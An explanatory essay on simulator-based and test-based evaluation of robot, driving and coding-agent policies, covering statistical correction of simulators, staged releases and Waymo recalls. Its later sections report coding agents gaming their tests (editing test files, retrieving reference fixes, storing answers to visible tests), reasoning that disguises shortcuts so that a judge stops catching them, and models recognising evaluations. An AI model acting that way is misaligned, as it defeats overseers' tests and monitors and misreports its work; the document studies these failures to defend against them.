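A simulator that covers the right situations can still give the wrong success rate. SimFoundry's simulated success rates for stacking dishes were 36 to 66 percentage points too low. A laboratory that can run 50 real trials and thousands of simulated ones can use the real trials to measure the simulator's average error, then correct the simulated success rate by that amount.

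### Correcting the simulated average

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For example, astronomers may label a few hundred galaxies by eye and have a computer label a million more, with some mistakes. In robotics, a simulated outcome replaces the computer's label.

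Suppose developers run n paired trials, where trial i has a real outcome yᵢ and a simulated outcome fᵢ (1 for success and 0 for failure). They also run N further simulations with outcomes gⱼ. Then

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ gⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ).

The second term, called the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes. Suppose that in 50 paired trials, a policy succeeds 60% of the time in reality and 68% in the simulator. In 1,000 further simulations, it succeeds 70% of the time. The simulator overestimated success by 8 percentage points on the paired trials, so the estimate is 70% − 8% = 62%.

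This estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is. If the true success rate is μ and the simulator's long-run average is S, the first term averages S and the second averages μ − S, so their sum averages μ. A useless simulator that reported success every time would give 100% + (60% − 100%) = 60%, which is the result of the real trials alone.

A software team could use the same formula, with test verdicts as the cheap outcomes and maintainers' reviews as the expensive ones.

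### How correlation sets the value of a simulator

A poor simulator can't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate less precise. The 50 real trials alone have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes disagree on the same trial. If they disagree on 8 of the 50, it is 5.7 points. If they disagree on 20, it is 9.0 points, and the developers would have done better to use the real trials alone. The two standard errors are equal at about 12 disagreements.

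We can express the same limit as a correlation. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the corrected estimate is

2(1 − ρ)σ²/n + σ²/N.

An estimate from the real trials alone has a variance of σ²/n, so the simulator helps only if ρ is greater than ½(1 + n/N). With 50 paired trials and 1,000 further simulations, the threshold is about 0.53.

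*PPI++* (2023) removes this threshold by giving the simulator a weight λ:

estimate = real average + λ × (average of further simulations − simulated average on the paired trials).

A weight λ of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. In the example, the estimate is 60% + λ × (70% − 68%). The policy did slightly worse than usual in the simulator on the 50 paired trials, which suggests those trials had slightly harder starting conditions than average. The real result of 60% is therefore probably a little low, and λ determines how far to raise it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

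The weighted version is a form of an older technique called control variates. A control variate is a quantity that correlates with the one we want to measure and whose average we already know or can find cheaply. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best weight reduces the variance to

(1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)) × σ²/n.

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in our example is 0.48, the estimate is 61%, and the variance is 24% lower than with real trials alone. The table shows how many real trials it would take, without simulations, to match the precision of 50 paired trials plus 1,000 further simulations, again assuming equal variances.

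| Correlation | Plain estimate (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 219 |

Running more simulations adds little once simulated trials far outnumber real ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulations would reduce the variance by only 25%, compared with 24% for the first 1,000. At that point, developers gain more by improving the simulator or running more real trials.

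Developers also have to estimate the best weight from the same few paired trials, and a bad estimate can add more error than the simulator removes. As a rule of thumb, *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a minimum correlation of 1/√(n/2 − 2) for one common way of choosing the weight, where n is the number of paired trials. That is about 0.21 for 50 trials and 0.35 for 20.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, criticise such methods because scarce real data limits how much developers can gain from plentiful simulated trials. Their alternative uses a collection of deliberately varied simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and gives more weight to real trials with more confident predictions. Unequal weights can bias the result, so the method beats a plain average only when it reduces variance by more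 than the square of the bias.

### SureSim's tests on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to robots in October 2025 with a method called SureSim. They tested two policies on a real arm. The first was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, which they tested on other objects. The second was π0, which they fine-tuned to put seven objects into a box, using 40 demonstrations for each object.

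The researchers gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they used up to 2,100 object models from an existing library. They gave partial credit, such as for grasping an object but failing to release it in the right place.

One simulated attempt is a noisy predictor of one real attempt, because a tiny change in position can alter the result. For each real starting position, the researchers simulated 20 attempts from points within a two-centimetre square and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real trials. These measures can raise the correlation between simulated and real results without more real trials.

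The table shows the results for 60 paired evaluations. For the diffusion policy, each evaluation was the average of five real attempts with one object.

| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Correlation between real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
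| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Saving in real trials | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

If pairing reduces the number of real evaluations needed by 20 to 25%, 60 paired evaluations give about as narrow a confidence interval as 75 to 80 real ones alone. For the diffusion policy, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160.

These savings are smaller than you would expect from the variances, probably because SureSim's intervals come with a guarantee that holds even for small samples. Sim2Val's intervals lack that guarantee, and Badithela and colleagues found that they could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew. Their test used a second simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers.

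The simulator did not help in the last column, which used the same robot, policy and simulator as the middle column but left out the starting position that was hardest both in simulation and in reality. Without that position, π0 succeeded in almost every real trial, and its few real failures were unrelated to its simulated ones. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, so correcting the simulated average gave a worse estimate than using the real scores alone. Much of the correlation in the middle column must have come from that one difficult position.

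The correlation between simulated and real results depends on the policy and the test conditions as well as the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers recheck the correction applied to simulated results whenever the policy or the conditions change. A useful simulator may also become uninformative if the policy improves until it rarely fails.

The guarantee also assumes that the paired trials and the further simulations come from the same mix of conditions. In SureSim, the further simulations used different objects, taken from a library. π0's average simulated score with four starting positions was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects, which lowers the estimate of its real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are just harder to handle, that drop is an error that the confidence interval doesn't account for. Badithela and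 colleagues filtered out library objects unlike the real ones, but they acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

Developers often need to know which of two policies is better, rather than how well one performs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that methods such as SureSim do not address this comparison. For such comparisons, better scoring may save more real trials than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that scoring partial progress instead of success or failure cut the number of real trials by about 45% in one set of comparisons.

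### Control variates in driving

Sim2Val's driving results were much better. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, and added 781 further simulations. Their estimate of the average distance to the nearest other vehicle had 82.9% lower variance than an estimate from the real drives alone. Achieving the same variance without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 further simulations, the variance was 69.5% lower.

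At the intersections, the correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. With 138 pairs and 781 further simulations, even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85%, so more simulations would have reduced it further. The correlation is high partly because the distance depends heavily on how crowded the recorded intersection was, and the reconstruction copies that. The correlation doesn't show that the simulator can predict which drives will end in a collision.

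A test with a four-legged robot was far less successful. The researchers compared how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 real runs and in matching simulations. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and control variates reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small neural network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance was only 6% lower than with all 200 real runs and no simulation. Luo and colleagues say that matching this result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the 50 pairs used for training, since a 6% reduction is worth only about 13 extra runs.

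Developers can also use control variates to combine two kinds of simulation. In one group of nuPlan scenes, open-loop scores, which take little compute, reduced the number of closed-loop runs needed from 715 to 350.

### Using data from earlier releases and other places

Paired trials are not always possible. A developer may have thousands of results from an older release or another country, but few from the current release in the place where it will operate. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) extends Sim2Val to such cases. It trains a neural network on all the available data to predict a real result from easily collected information, such as a camera image of the scene. It then averages the network's predictions over many scenes from the intended conditions and corrects that average using real results held out from training.

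The older data affect the estimate only through the predictions, which they can make better or worse. This partly addresses the problem that a long driving record is weak evidence of how a new release will perform. The old miles can help predict where the new release will do well or badly, but only trials of the new release determine the correction.

In the first driving test, the researchers used results from the United States to help evaluate a policy in Germany, which reduced the variance by 15 to 20%. In the second, they used 1,000 results from each of five earlier policies to help evaluate a sixth with 200 results of its own, which reduced the variance by 38.4%. But the first test compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the second used closed-loop simulation as a substitute for reality, so neither measured how a real car drove.

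A third test did use a real robot, which stacked one block on another. The researchers had 100 real attempts, 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy, and 200 photographs of blocks they arranged without running the robot. A network that predicted success from the initial image reduced the variance for every data split they tried.

Control variates can also help in training. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use simulated data only to reduce the noise in each update, so errors in the simulator do not change what the policy learns on average. This requires knowing how much more often each situation occurs in reality than in the simulator. They also prove that the simulator can reduce only the noise that comes from which situations happen to be in the real data, not the randomness in what happens after a real action.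 On simulated MuJoCo tasks, the method did as well as or better than mixing real and simulated data.

### Random trials and rare failures

All these estimates require real trials drawn at random from the conditions of use. Suppose 90% of a robot's work is easy, and it succeeds at that work 95% of the time both in reality and in the simulator. In the other 10%, it succeeds 40% of the time in reality and 70% in the simulator. Its true success rate is 89.5%, and the simulator's average is 92.5%. Random paired trials would, on average, give a correction of −3 points, which recovers the true rate. If the developers instead choose difficult conditions for half of their paired trials, the average correction is −15 points and the estimate drops to 77.5%.

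Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often contain too many interesting or dangerous situations, and that Sim2Val does not yet correct for this. Developers who know how often these situations actually occur can reweight the trials to match, as in importance sampling.

Random trials still reveal little about rare failures. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of real trials but only 0.1% of simulated ones. If real and simulated failures are independent, there is a 58% chance that 50 paired trials contain no failures of either kind. The real and simulated results then match in every pair, so the estimated correction is zero. With 10,000 further simulations, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.1%, with an apparent 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.16%. The true rate is more than six times the upper limit. By the rule of three, 50 pairs without a mismatch are consistent with a mismatch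 rate of up to about 6%, so a valid interval would have to be far wider.

Fatal crashes on the road are much rarer than that. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the human death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Even if a simulator reduced the requirement as much as Sim2Val did at intersections, about 1.5 billion real miles would still be needed. The simulator would also have to predict deaths as accurately as it predicted distances, and developers could check that only by comparing simulated deaths with a large number of real ones.

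## Stopping the learner from exploiting the simulator or the tests

Real trials can correct a simulator's average error for one fixed policy. If the policy then trains in that simulator, it may learn to exploit errors that hardly affected those trials. Similarly, in the earlier example, the coding agent's rare shortcut became more common over four rounds of training.

### Why the best score is usually too high

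The problem appears even when developers only choose among finished policies. Suppose they test five policies in a simulator whose errors average zero.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator error | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −6 | 64% |
| B | 66% | +1 | 67% |
| C | 64% | −3 | 61% |
| D | 62% | +9 | 71% |
| E | 60% | −1 | 59% |

Real and simulated success rates both average 64.4%. Policy D ranks first in simulation because the simulator's error favors it most, so developers who choose it will expect 71% success and get 62%. Policy A, which performs best in reality, ranks third in simulation.

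The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every candidate has a real success rate of 60%, and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the top simulator score will be about 68% among 10 candidates, 73% among 100 and 76% among 1,000, even though every candidate is equally good.

If the true success rates also vary, with the same standard deviation as the simulator's errors, choosing the candidate with the best score does help. The winner among 100 candidates then scores about 78% and actually succeeds about 69% of the time. If we double the simulator's errors, the winner scores about 88% but actually succeeds only about 66% of the time.

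*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to domain randomization. Developers can train on only n random settings of the simulator, so they look for the policy parameters θ with the highest average return over those settings, Ĵₙ(θ). If J(θ) is the average return over all possible settings, the bias is

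E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0.

The bias can't be negative. The truly best policy's score on n random settings is right on average. The policy that scores highest on those settings always scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its average score can't be lower than the best policy's true score.

The bias shrinks as the number of settings, n, grows. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate how far a policy has adapted to its particular settings and stop training when the estimate is small enough. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training. However, adding settings can't remove an error they all share, such as a physics engine's approximation of friction.

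The size of the curse varies a lot between datasets. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measured it for rules that pick a fixed number of cases to treat. Evaluating a rule on the data used to produce it overstated the rule's value by 23.6% on one dataset and 6.9% on another, but there was no overstatement on two others.

Scoring errors can do more damage in training than in choosing among finished policies, because each update moves the policy towards higher scores and so towards any error that raises them. World models that overpredict success make this kind of error. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, concludes that a one-time correction no longer holds after the next round of training, because the policy has moved towards situations that the verifier (which supplies the reward) misjudges.

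### Exploited physics bugs

Researchers met this problem decades ago in artificial evolution, where a program copies and varies simulated creatures and keeps those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures that swam in simulated water. His simulator computed motion with Euler integration, the simplest method, and some creatures exploited its errors to reach impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

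Twitching worked because the simulator's energy error grows rapidly with the frequency of the movement. Suppose a limb swings f times a second on a frictionless spring, and the simulator updates both position and velocity from their old values. Each time step of Δt seconds then multiplies the limb's energy by 1 + (2πfΔt)². With one-millisecond steps, after one second a limb that swings once a second has gained about 4% in energy, which an engineer might not notice, while a limb that twitches ten times a second has about 51 times its original energy. Engines that compute the new position from the new velocity largely avoid this fault.

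In another case, the simulator's time step depended on the creature's size, and evolution exploited the resulting numerical errors. Such cases show that an error can be negligible for ordinary movement and still determine what a search finds. The collection can't show how common these exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions partly for being surprising.

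### How often coding agents take shortcuts

A coding agent has more ways to exploit its test harness, because it can often read and change parts of it. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several problems occurred in Huawei's system for training coding agents before defences were added.

| Problem | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
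| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access from outside the agent's control |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo such edits |
| Harness applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

The last row describes a fault in the harness that rewards the agent regardless of what it does. The other rows count behaviour that may sometimes be innocent, since programmers often read a project's history to understand its code. Du and colleagues say that their defences address the problems they observed but don't guarantee protection against others. Isolation can also fail. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations had let its models break into three real organisations' systems, so developers also need to check that the isolation works.

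In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team measured which agent behaviours went with passing the tests, after removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off the network where a task did not need it. Agents passed about 60% of the time overall. Attempts that interfered with the harness passed only 41% of the time. Attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, but made up just 4.3% of the total. These are correlations, and agents may interfere with the harness mostly on tasks they can't solve. Still, training would be expected to amplify the retrieval of published solutions, because those attempts passed more often.

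The Qwen Team judges a reward by whether it is scalable (developers can produce it cheaply enough for training), faithful (it reflects what the user wants) and robust (it stays accurate on unusual or adversarial attempts, including those of an improving policy). Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but measure little of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges can measure more of it, but a policy can learn to exploit them. When such judges scored web pages from the code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem.

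To make the tests more robust, the team added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network use and file edits. The monitor reduces the reward for any attempt that matches a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list.

The table gives the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

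| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Developers who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although more than 40% of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. Training with the monitor produced a large improvement, but the same monitor was used to measure it. The monitor misses shortcuts that aren't on its list and flags honest attempts that resemble shortcuts. An independent review of the unflagged passes would make the result much stronger.

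### Comparing visible and held-out tests

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, can reveal exploitation without a list of known shortcuts. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programs to build from scratch, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test requires both in one query. The gap between the two sets of tests is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

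Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. The largest gap between visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs also had large gaps.

In the most blatant case, an agent that had to write a C compiler instead produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software selected candidates by their score on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

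Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking, but they acknowledge that such failures are not deliberate. The gap includes ordinary programming errors as well as exploitation.

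Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other programs. They suggest that richer tests help when the agent could already write the program properly but lacked the feedback to do so. They suggest the tests help less when combining the features is too difficult for the agent, and may even lead it to make conflicting fixes. The evidence for the database is thin because that task has only 11 held-out tests, so an improvement of 26 points amounts to about three tests.

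More searching did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores. In an earlier study included in the SpecBench paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program alone, and the held-out score measured its effect on training a complete model. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The researchers also asked agents to review their own work for shortcuts whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the rate of false improvements from 78.5% to 59.1% on these tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another set.

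Held-out tests also become less reliable if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of an agent would each pass 70% of all possible tests, and each version's failures are unrelated to the others'. On a held-out set of 100 tests, the highest score will be about 79% on average. Developers therefore need another set of tests that they don't use to choose a version.

### Repairs, penalties and filters

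Researchers disagree about how much training amplifies a verifier's errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes some studies that found training robust to such errors, with any hacking inherited from the starting model, and others that found strong amplification. Its own experiments suggest that amplification depends largely on whether the same shortcut works across many tasks. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, so counting errors is a poor way to decide which to fix first.

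In most studies, nobody knows which training attempts were really correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. The policy trained on a deliberately faulty verifier while an exact verifier scored every attempt. Training on one overly lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training on the exact verifier in every repetition.

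In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a similar hidden check to compare remedies. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on 256 Python projects whose harnesses had known flaws, such as editable tests or readable answers. They tested it on 120 new tasks with unrepaired harnesses. The last column shows the share of these tasks that the model genuinely solved at least once in eight attempts.

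| Remedy during training | Shortcuts in training | Shortcuts on new tasks | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalise runs, judging reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalise runs, judging code only | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalise runs, using execution checks | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Drop every task with a flagged run | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
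| Ignore flagged runs | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair harnesses individually before training | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| The same, copying repairs to similar projects | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, copying repairs | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Before training, the model solved 24.2% of the new tasks and took no shortcuts on them. When trained without a remedy, it took few shortcuts during the first 50 steps, but they were common by step 72, so developers who checked only the early steps would have found little wrong.

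Penalties can teach a model to disguise its shortcuts. When the judge read the model's reasoning as well as its code, the reasoning began to present reading the stored answers as routine preparation to speed up the program, and the judge soon caught fewer than 1% of the shortcuts. A judge that saw only the code was harder to fool, but it flagged 5.6% of valid solutions and penalised about 86 of them for every real exploit. The execution checks also penalised valid programs that ran out of time. Even so, penalties based on code or execution nearly eliminated shortcuts and greatly improved the model. The Qwen Team's monitor, which relies on recorded actions, also worked well. The case against penalties is strongest when the judge relies on the model's explanation of its work.

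Dropping every task that has a flagged run fails differently, by removing too many tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of valid runs, a task with 16 valid runs has a 56% chance of being dropped (1 − 0.95¹⁶). In the experiment, 251 of the 256 tasks had been dropped by step 55. Ignoring only the flagged runs kept every task, but in 18% of the groups the remaining runs had no difference in reward, so the learner could not learn from them.

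Lu and colleagues prefer to repair the harness. A flagged run keeps its reward, so the policy gains nothing by hiding the shortcut at that step. A larger model then proposes a change to the harness, which takes effect only if it passes three checks:

- the task description and the scored tests remain intact;
- the exploit now fails;
- known correct solutions still pass.

These checks also protect honest runs. If the detector flags a valid solution, a change that makes that solution fail should make other correct solutions fail too, so the software rejects the change, as it did for all 448 false alarms. This works only if correct solutions behave alike under the tests, which is not true of a harness that already rejects some correct patches.

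Repair also worked on 32 tasks whose harnesses were secure but had only two or three tests each. The software ran passing programs on new inputs and looked for inputs where their outputs differed, since at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong. It then added tests for those inputs, and the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

Harnesses have to be repaired early, before the model develops a habit of taking shortcuts. When Lu and colleagues began repairs after 80 steps of training with a penalty that had failed, shortcuts on the training tasks disappeared within two steps because the harnesses no longer rewarded them. But on new tasks with unrepaired harnesses, the model still took shortcuts in 85.7% of its attempts.

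The experiment probably makes repair look easier than it would be elsewhere. The researchers built the flaws in families of 32 similar projects, so 11 original repairs and 341 copies could secure all 256 projects. They also trained the starting model on 3,000 examples of shortcuts, so 36.9% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary model would cheat. The tasks were single edits to Python code, and each remedy had about one training run. Repair beat ignoring flagged runs by only 6.7 points, and with a delay of 50 steps it solved 39.2% of the new tasks, no more than the better penalties. There is strong evidence for closing loopholes early, but only modest evidence that repair beats a well-designed penalty.

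### Renewing the verifier as the policy improves

Developers can find and fix some flaws in a harness by attacking it before training. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes verifiers that treat the agent's code as hostile. They rebuild the submitted program from its source, run it without access to the expected answers and stop the agent's processes before computing the reward. The researchers then submitted programs to these verifiers that were designed to earn reward without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses agents' exploits to guide repairs, checks that honest solutions still pass and tests the repaired verifier against stronger agents.

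These precautions can't anticipate every shortcut a policy will find. The Qwen Team therefore argues that no fixed reward stays effective and that the verifier must keep improving along with the policy. Its regularly updated list of shortcuts is one way to do this. But updating the verifier takes continual work, and a reviewer who samples attempts may miss a rare new exploit until training has made it common. Changing the verifier also changes what the score means, so developers have to rerun old versions of the policy before they can compare them with new ones. Adding tests doesn't guarantee a better agent either, as the SWE-Gym experiment showed.

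Simulators can be renewed in a similar way. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a critic to find where a learned simulator is wrong and concentrates the next round of learning there. In one demonstration, an agent had to pass through a small gap in a wall, where the wind was complicated. The first data came from random movements, and later rounds focused on the gap until the simulator predicted the wind accurately. A robotics lab would need to run new real-world trials where the simulator fails.

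### Models that recognise a test

A policy can also mislead developers without exploiting any error in the oracle, by behaving well in tests and differently in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six language models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information is therefore present inside the models, but this result doesn't show that it changes their behavior.

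Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Held-out tests offer little protection against this, since a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release.

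## Releasing in stages and learning from failures in use

To compare a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, developers have to release it before they know how well it will do. They limit the possible harm by giving it more freedom in stages.

| Stage | Car | Robot | Software | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Plans a path while a person or the old release drives | Proposes movements while a person steers the arm | Answers copies of real requests, but users never see the answers | Engineers have explained the disagreements and fixed the dangerous ones |
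| Supervised use | Drives with a specialist ready to take over | Works with a person at the stop button | Staff check each result | Few interventions that prevented harm, in every condition planned for the next stage |
| Limited release | Carries passengers in chosen areas and weather | Handles a fixed set of objects | Serves a small share of users | Failure rates no worse than before, with enough use to detect a difference |
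| Wider release | Enters new cities and types of road | Handles new objects at new sites | Serves everyone | Trials in each new condition, then continued monitoring |

### Silent running and supervised use

A new driving release can run silently, which means it plans from live sensor data but does not control the car. Engineers log the moments when its plan differs from what the driver does. If it plans ten times a second and one plan in 10,000 differs, a single car produces 3.6 differences an hour and a thousand cars produce 3,600. People can't review that many, so an automated evaluator such as Waymo's Critic has to sort them first.

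Silent running exposes the software to real roadworks, weather and sensor faults as often as they occur, but it is an open-loop test, so the log doesn't show how other drivers would have responded to the software's choices. Engineers can replay a disagreement in a closed-loop simulator, but the result then depends on how the simulated drivers behave. Silent tests of other kinds of software have a similar limit. A new version of a shop's website can calculate prices for real orders, as long as it can't charge anyone's card, but the test doesn't show how customers would have reacted to its pages.

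During supervised use, the system acts and a person can stop it. A nervous supervisor takes over sooner and more often, so the number of takeovers partly reflects the supervisor's caution. Engineers therefore simulate what would have happened without each takeover. Supervisors also pay less attention when little goes wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at her phone.

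A robot laboratory can reduce the damage from supervised mistakes by limiting the arm's force and speed. It still needs new trials whenever it adds objects or positions because a correction to simulated scores may not carry over to new conditions, as the SureSim experiments showed.

### Releasing to a few users or places first

Software teams usually start with a canary release, in which they send a new version to a small share of users and compare its errors with the old version's. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day. If the new version doubles the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the team would expect about 20 errors a day, compared with 10 in an equal sample from the old version. Chance could explain that difference, but not the difference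 after ten days, when the totals would be about 200 and 100. A ten-day trial in the middle of the month would still miss a fault that appears only when the accounts close at the end of the month.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The update used a 21st input field, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in that field. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later introduced staged releases for such updates. Even with the same tests, a canary release would have confined the damage to a few machines.

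Robotaxi companies release their cars in stages by location rather than by share of users. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities and expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then in Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. By then, the company had years of driverless experience on surface streets, but those miles gave little evidence of how the cars would handle a lane closure at freeway speed.

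### The flood recall

In May 2026, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to recall 3,791 vehicles. On roads with higher speed limits, the cars could slow down after detecting a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross, but then drive into it anyway.

Waymo's recall was prompted by an empty car that reached deep water on April 20, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and continued at reduced speed after detecting the water. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, where crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on April 4.

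Waymo restricted its service on the day of the second incident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and the report doesn't describe that remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the interim limits had not kept them away from every flood.

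Such a limit reduces exposure to flooded roads without changing how the policy handles them. It can take effect within hours, long before engineers have built and tested a better response. But it relies on a forecast and a map to predict flooding, so it can miss a road flooded by a blocked drain.

### The work-zone recall

The second recall covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service identified and responded to closures.

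On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to the report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

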